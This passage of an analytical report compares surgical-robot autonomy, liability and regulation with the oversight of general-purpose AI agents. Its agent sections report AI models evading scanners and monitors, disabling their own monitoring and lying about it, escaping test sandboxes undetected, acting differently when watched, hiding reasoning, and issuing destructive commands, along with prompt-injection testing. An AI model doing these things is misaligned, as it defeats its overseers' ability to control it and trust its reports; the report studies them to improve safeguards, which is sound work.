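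The facts of the case matter more than the robot's level of autonomy. If the robot displayed the planned cut, waited 20 seconds and received the surgeon's approval, the surgeon would find it difficult to defend against a claim. If it reached the duct and closed the scissors within a second, a court should ask whether anyone could have stopped it. A pause protects the patient but also shifts liability towards the surgeon. This might tempt companies to have their robots ask for approval very often, even when the surgeon can't see enough to judge.

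In the United States, a device's route to market can affect whether a patient can sue the manufacturer. In 2008, the Supreme Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, because the FDA has reviewed the device's safety in detail. In 1996, the Court had allowed such claims against a device cleared through a 510(k). A company that accepted premarket approval, the most demanding route, would gain some legal protection, and patients would lose one way to obtain compensation.

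Manufacturers often argue that they have to warn only the doctor, who then advises the patient. In 2017, the Supreme Court of Washington State held that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought its robot. That duty also makes sense for a learned policy, since the hospital decides who gets training and when to install an update.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and explicitly includes software. A patient has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects introduced by updates under its control, so it would be liable for a faulty retrained policy even if the original was safe.

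Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that components managed by different parties can interact in ways that cause harm, even if none of the parties acted incompetently. For example, a hospital might replace a camera with an approved newer model whose colours the policy handles badly, and a patient might be injured even though nobody broke a rule. A contract can settle in advance which company or hospital pays, provided it doesn't take away the patient's right to claim.

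### Does a deciding robot practise medicine?

Lee and colleagues repeat Yang and colleagues' concern that a robot at level 4 or 5 might be practising medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate. They conclude that medical societies would have to work with regulators and engineers to evaluate such robots.

This is a weak argument against the FDA's authority. The definition of a device in US law includes machines intended to treat disease, with no exception for machines that make decisions. Automated defibrillators already decide whether to give a shock, and the FDA regulates them. The law bars the agency from interfering with a health care practitioner's choice of a legally marketed device for a patient, but a robot isn't a practitioner, so this protects the surgeon's decision to use the robot, not the robot's own decisions.

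Once a robot is on the market, surgeons can use it in ways the FDA never reviewed. Khanna and colleagues recall that the agency has had to warn about unauthorised uses of robotic surgery for cancer. A surgeon could similarly start the clip-and-cut policy on a patient whose anatomy was not covered in its tests. If the robot could reliably recognise such cases, the company could program it not to start. Hospitals could also restrict who may supervise it and on which patients, just as they decide which operations each surgeon may perform.

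### Whether the surgeon's final decision is enough

Lee and colleagues observe that current robots at autonomy levels 2 and 3 reduce risk by having the surgeon review and choose what the robot will do. They think this may be adequate for today's robots but not for more autonomous ones. Khanna and colleagues likewise find that the rules suit lower levels of autonomy, and call for common performance measures and trials that focus on patient outcomes.

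A defender of the current system could reply that regulators already have the powers they need. The FDA can reject a predicate, demand a trial, write special controls and order a recall. ISO 14971 and the EU's device rules both require manufacturers to make the design safe first, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training only for the risks that remain. A company that relied on an alert surgeon when it could have added a governor or a pause would not be following the rules as written.

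This reply is convincing about the powers but less so about the evidence. In a risk analysis, the company would estimate something like

injury rate = rate of dangerous errors × share of those errors the surgeon fails to stop

If the policy makes a dangerous error in one operation out of 100 and surgeons stop 90% of these errors, one patient in 1,000 is injured. If surgeons stop only half, one in 200 is injured. The company can measure the policy's error rate on tissue, but there appears to be no published figure for how often surgeons stop the errors.

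A standard usability test wouldn't show that surgeons reliably stop the robot's errors. FDA guidance from 2016 recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. Even if 15 surgeons each stopped one planted error, the true share of missed errors could still be as high as 18%. To show that surgeons miss fewer than 5%, they would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row, preferably with a different surgeon each time and with the errors hidden among many uneventful runs. Regulators could require such a test under existing rules, and should for any robot whose safety depends on a surgeon stopping it in time.

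## Which lessons carry over to general-purpose AI agents

General-purpose agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many kinds of multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program, compiling a market report or answering customers' emails. People supervise them much as they supervise surgical robots, with approvals, automatic limits and a way to stop them. The table shows how the work was divided in the surgical cases, using the IEC's four functions.

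| Case | Generates options | Selects | Executes | Monitors | Who can stop it, and how fast | What was shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci, teleoperated | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, at once | Routine use, in about 3.2 million operations in 2025 |
| ROBODOC, milling bone | Surgeon, with software | Surgeon | Robot | Robot and surgeon | Surgeon, with a stop button; sensors, automatically | Straighter implants than by hand, but more dislocated hips |
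| STAR, stitching bowel | Software | Surgeon | Robot | Robot and surgeon | Operator, before each stitch | About two-thirds of stitches right first time in live pigs |
| SRT-H, clipping and cutting | Policy | Policy | Robot | Policy and researchers | Researchers, in an unmeasured time | Eight dead pig gallbladders out of eight |
| Rabbit appendix policy | Policy | Policy, after the surgeon sets the phase | Robot | Surgeon and governor | Governor, from joint readings taken 1,000 times a second; surgeon, in an unmeasured time | Three live rabbits out of four |
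| TruDi, navigation | Surgeon, with software | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, relying on the display | Surgeon, at once if the error is noticeable | At least 100 reports since 2021, with no proven cause |

These cases suggest six lessons for AI agents. Agent researchers have already borrowed autonomy scales from older machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces these scales to undersea teleoperation and self-driving cars. The comparisons with surgery are inferences from two sets of evidence that different people collected for different purposes.

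### Grade autonomy by task and function

A single level says little about a surgical robot. The Senhance is at level 2 although the surgeon performs all the surgery.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate each level with the same example, a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

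| Level | User's role | How the agent works on the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and the user can comment or pause it but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
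| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

The model, tools and computer are the same at all five levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from both the agent's capability and the range of things its tools let it do. An agent that does sums all day without supervision is highly autonomous, but can do little damage if its only tool is a calculator.

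"Level 2" is as ambiguous for an AI agent as for a surgical robot, because scales for agents also define their levels differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades independence separately from permission to act, and reserves its top level for agents that can delegate work to other agents, an ability the surgical scales don't cover. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes a scale on which level 1 means one automated task and level 2 means a range of tasks, so a higher level on that scale partly means a broader job.

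The four functions show more clearly who decides. If a programming agent has to ask before every command, it generates and executes the commands, but the user selects which ones to run. If the user turns the requests off, the agent makes that selection too, although its abilities haven't changed.

An agent's tasks are open-ended, so nobody can list and grade them all in advance. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse whenever the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed. They also acknowledge that an agent at level 4 can be about as risky as one at level 5 if the user only has to click "approve".

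Their proposed test can also conflict with their view that autonomy is separate from capability. Testers could first run the agent without help and class it as level 5 if it succeeded, so a capable agent designed to consult its user would get the highest grade. Grading kinds of action would be more practical. For example, a company could let an agent read files freely, edit them if the changes are logged, and pay invoices only after approval.

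### Get a plan approved before an irreversible step

Bone-milling robots don't cut until the surgeon has approved the plan. Data from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company Anthropic, suggest that people examine an agent's plans more critically than its individual actions. Users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures don't show how often people catch something dangerous, since most commands are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan because another approach seems better.

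Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when an AI coding agent asks for permission to run them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. But even if real users did three times as well, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

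People would probably pay more attention to approval requests if agents made fewer of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that paused only for these would ask for approval about once every 125 actions. The figure comes from a Claude model that judged each action separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over several steps.

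An approved plan can also leave out something important, as ROBODOC's plan left out the hip muscle. OpenAI describes a long-running model that took a series of steps to get round an automatic scanner. Each step could look acceptable alone, but together they could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions.

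The plan "fix the failing tests" is as vague as SRT-H's instruction to cut a tube. Approval is more useful if the plan also lists which files the agent may change and where it may send data, because a separate program can then check that the agent keeps to those limits.

### Put hard limits outside the policy

In the fourth rabbit, the governor stopped the arm because a joint was near its limit, without having to interpret the camera image. Agents can have similar limits, such as spending caps, accounts with few permissions, and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring.

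The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tightened such limits after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, then restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming them.

A limit is outside the policy only if the policy can't change it. The rabbit policy could only move the instruments and request cutting current, so it couldn't rewrite the governor. A programming agent may be able to change its monitor, because its job is to change software and the monitor is software. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened the systems that monitored them during routine coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026),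 both had treated ordinary instructions as permission, and one then falsely denied what it had done.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Part of the remedy is to give an agent's account no permission to alter the agent's monitor, whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or evading oversight.

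Anthropic's automated check runs separately from the agent, but it is a learned program and makes mistakes. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89%). The programmer Simon Willison points out that the other 11% would have gone through, though he agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe either. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Requiring both the check and a person to approve each command would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

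Hard limits work less well for agents because much of the harm an agent can do is difficult to measure. A governor can easily detect that an instrument is five millimetres out of place at the trocar, but no fixed rule can reliably detect that an agent is sending a customer the wrong contract. Blocking all email would make the agent useless for that job.

Poorly built limits can also fail. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that when Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the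 most complicated actions, which suggests that stronger sandboxes help even when they aren't perfect.

### Do not count on takeover where harm outruns reaction

An AI agent can do damage in less time than the shortest rabbit operation, which lasted 14.7 seconds. Anthropic reports that one of its own agents tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a person watching the agent's log might have noticed them only afterwards.

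OpenAI's monitoring of its customers' agents has a similar delay. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo earlier actions. If an agent sends five emails a second and someone takes 20 seconds to notice and stop it, 100 emails will have gone out.

Experienced users of AI agents seem to monitor the agent more closely while approving fewer of its actions. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that people don't need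 to approve every action if they can intervene when it matters.

That is reasonable for much programming work, where mistakes can be fixed later. But the interruptions are weak evidence that users stop harm in time. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. In Mackworth's experiment, people watching a clock were already missing more signals after half an hour.

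Agents can also stop themselves, which reduces the need for a person to take over. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. An agent that hasn't recognised its mistake has no reason to ask, so a payment or a deletion should trigger a pause even if the agent is certain. When an agent is drafting a report, it is usually enough that a person can step in later.

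### Do not infer safety from offline scores or a few successes

SRT-H's eight successes were compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Tests of agents can be much larger, but their size can mislead. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 scenarios in which the material an agent reads contains hidden malicious instructions. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check switched on. If the attempts were independent, the highest success rate compatible with this result would be

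1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%

Ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent, just as 17 tasks on one gallbladder are not. Counting each scenario once gives

1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%

The testers had also tuned the attacks to an older Claude model, so attacks written for the newer ones might succeed more often.

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which no surgical policy does. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its reasoning about how people are grading or monitoring it, in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. According to ifeng, AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem.

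Developers therefore also need evidence from real use. OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened, then examine whether the chatbot did something wrong. This method finds problems only after they have reached users, and it misses problems that didn't worsen the user's mood.

The surgical lesson applies less strongly to agents in one respect. The rabbit team's misleading scores came from comparing predictions with recordings, whereas most agent tests let the agent act and face the consequences of its errors. Engineers can repeat such tests thousands of times without using an animal. A good score is useful evidence about the tasks tested, but different scores can support different conclusions. In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions, yet it could evade monitors of its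 written reasoning when told to.

### Report incidents together with how often the system is used

The reports about TruDi are hard to interpret without the number of operations, and public counts of agent incidents similarly lack figures for how much the agents were used. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced voluntary disclosures in September 2026, with six reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company disclosed four more a month later. OpenAI had rated two of the new incidents critical, but they did not become public until months after they happened. The total could have grown because OpenAI's agents were behaving worse, because people were using them more, or because the company was searching for incidents more thoroughly.

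OpenAI must have some of the missing figures. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the company's monitoring system reviews tens of millions of interactions with the coding agents OpenAI uses internally.

New state laws require AI developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

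These deadlines are shorter than the 30 days that US device makers usually have, but the laws cover fewer events. California's law covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control over a model. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that removes its monitor during routine coding would probably not be covered. Device makers, by contrast, must report some malfunctions that harmed nobody. Neither state law requires developers to publish how many tasks their agents performed.

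METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records less serious events too. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each incident by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop it. The lowest of the four tiers covers agents that stay within their task, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. This scale suits near misses because an incident can get a high grade even if nobody was hurt.

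Choosing a unit of use is harder for agents than for surgery, where one can count operations. If one task in 1,000 leads to an incident and each task takes 50 actions, the rate is one incident per 50,000 actions. A new version that takes 100 actions per task would halve that rate without being any safer. Incidents per task, reported separately for each kind of task, would be a better measure. Companies should also publish what share of tasks they checked for incidents, since otherwise the companies that check the most will seem to have the most dangerous agents.

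### One patient, or thousands of tasks at once

A surgical policy works on one patient and a known task, within a small space and beside a surgeon who could do the job by hand. The rabbit policy controlled the instruments for 66 seconds in total. By contrast, a company might run 10,000 copies of a general-purpose agent, each doing 20 tasks a day. If one task in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, there will be an average of two serious failures a day, and nobody knows in advance which tasks will fail. Copies of the same model also share weaknesses, so one malicious web page could mislead many of them.

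An agent's user may also be unable to judge its work. A surgeon knows what a safe cut looks like, but someone who asks an agent for a legal analysis may be asking because they can't write one. Feng and colleagues note that involving users can make the result worse when the information is too complex for them to understand, and they offer this as one possible reason to build a level 5 agent. It is at least as good a reason to have someone who understands the subject supervise the agent.

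The biggest difference is that general-purpose agents can reason about whoever is overseeing them, whereas the rabbit policy had no information about whether the surgeon was paying attention. Feng and colleagues ask whether a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

Monitoring such agents is becoming harder. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than expected.

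One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning, which a monitor can read. ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

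These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use. Still, written reasoning is becoming less reliable for supervisors. SRT-H's displayed instruction might have little effect on the movement that follows, but the system could not tailor its wording to the surgeon reading it, whereas an agent could tailor its written reasoning to its supervisor.

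### Actions that can wait, be replayed or be undone

Agents are also easier to oversee than surgical robots in several ways. An engineer can usually pause an agent safely in the middle of a task, whereas pausing a surgical robot can leave tissue stretched or a vessel bleeding. If the agent has damaged a file, the engineer can restore an earlier copy. With a complete log and a saved copy of the starting conditions, the engineer can also replay the task with one instruction changed to see whether the mistake happens again. Surgeons can't rerun an operation this way because the first attempt has already changed the patient.

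An automated monitor can also interpret more of what an agent is about to do than a surgical robot's governor can. Before an agent sends code anywhere, Claude Code's automated check looks at whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and can block the action. In Anthropic's experiment, the check's success rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

These advantages have limits. Restoring a file doesn't retrieve a copy that the agent has sent to a stranger, and a replay may turn out differently because a website has changed or the model makes a different random choice. An agent connected to a factory or a laboratory can also cause irreversible physical damage.

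Engineers can, however, design many software actions to be reversible. They can hold outgoing emails in a queue for ten minutes, or keep deleted records for a month before erasing them. The user then has time to notice a mistake and cancel the action, whereas the surgeon in the rabbit operations had no such time once the current was on.
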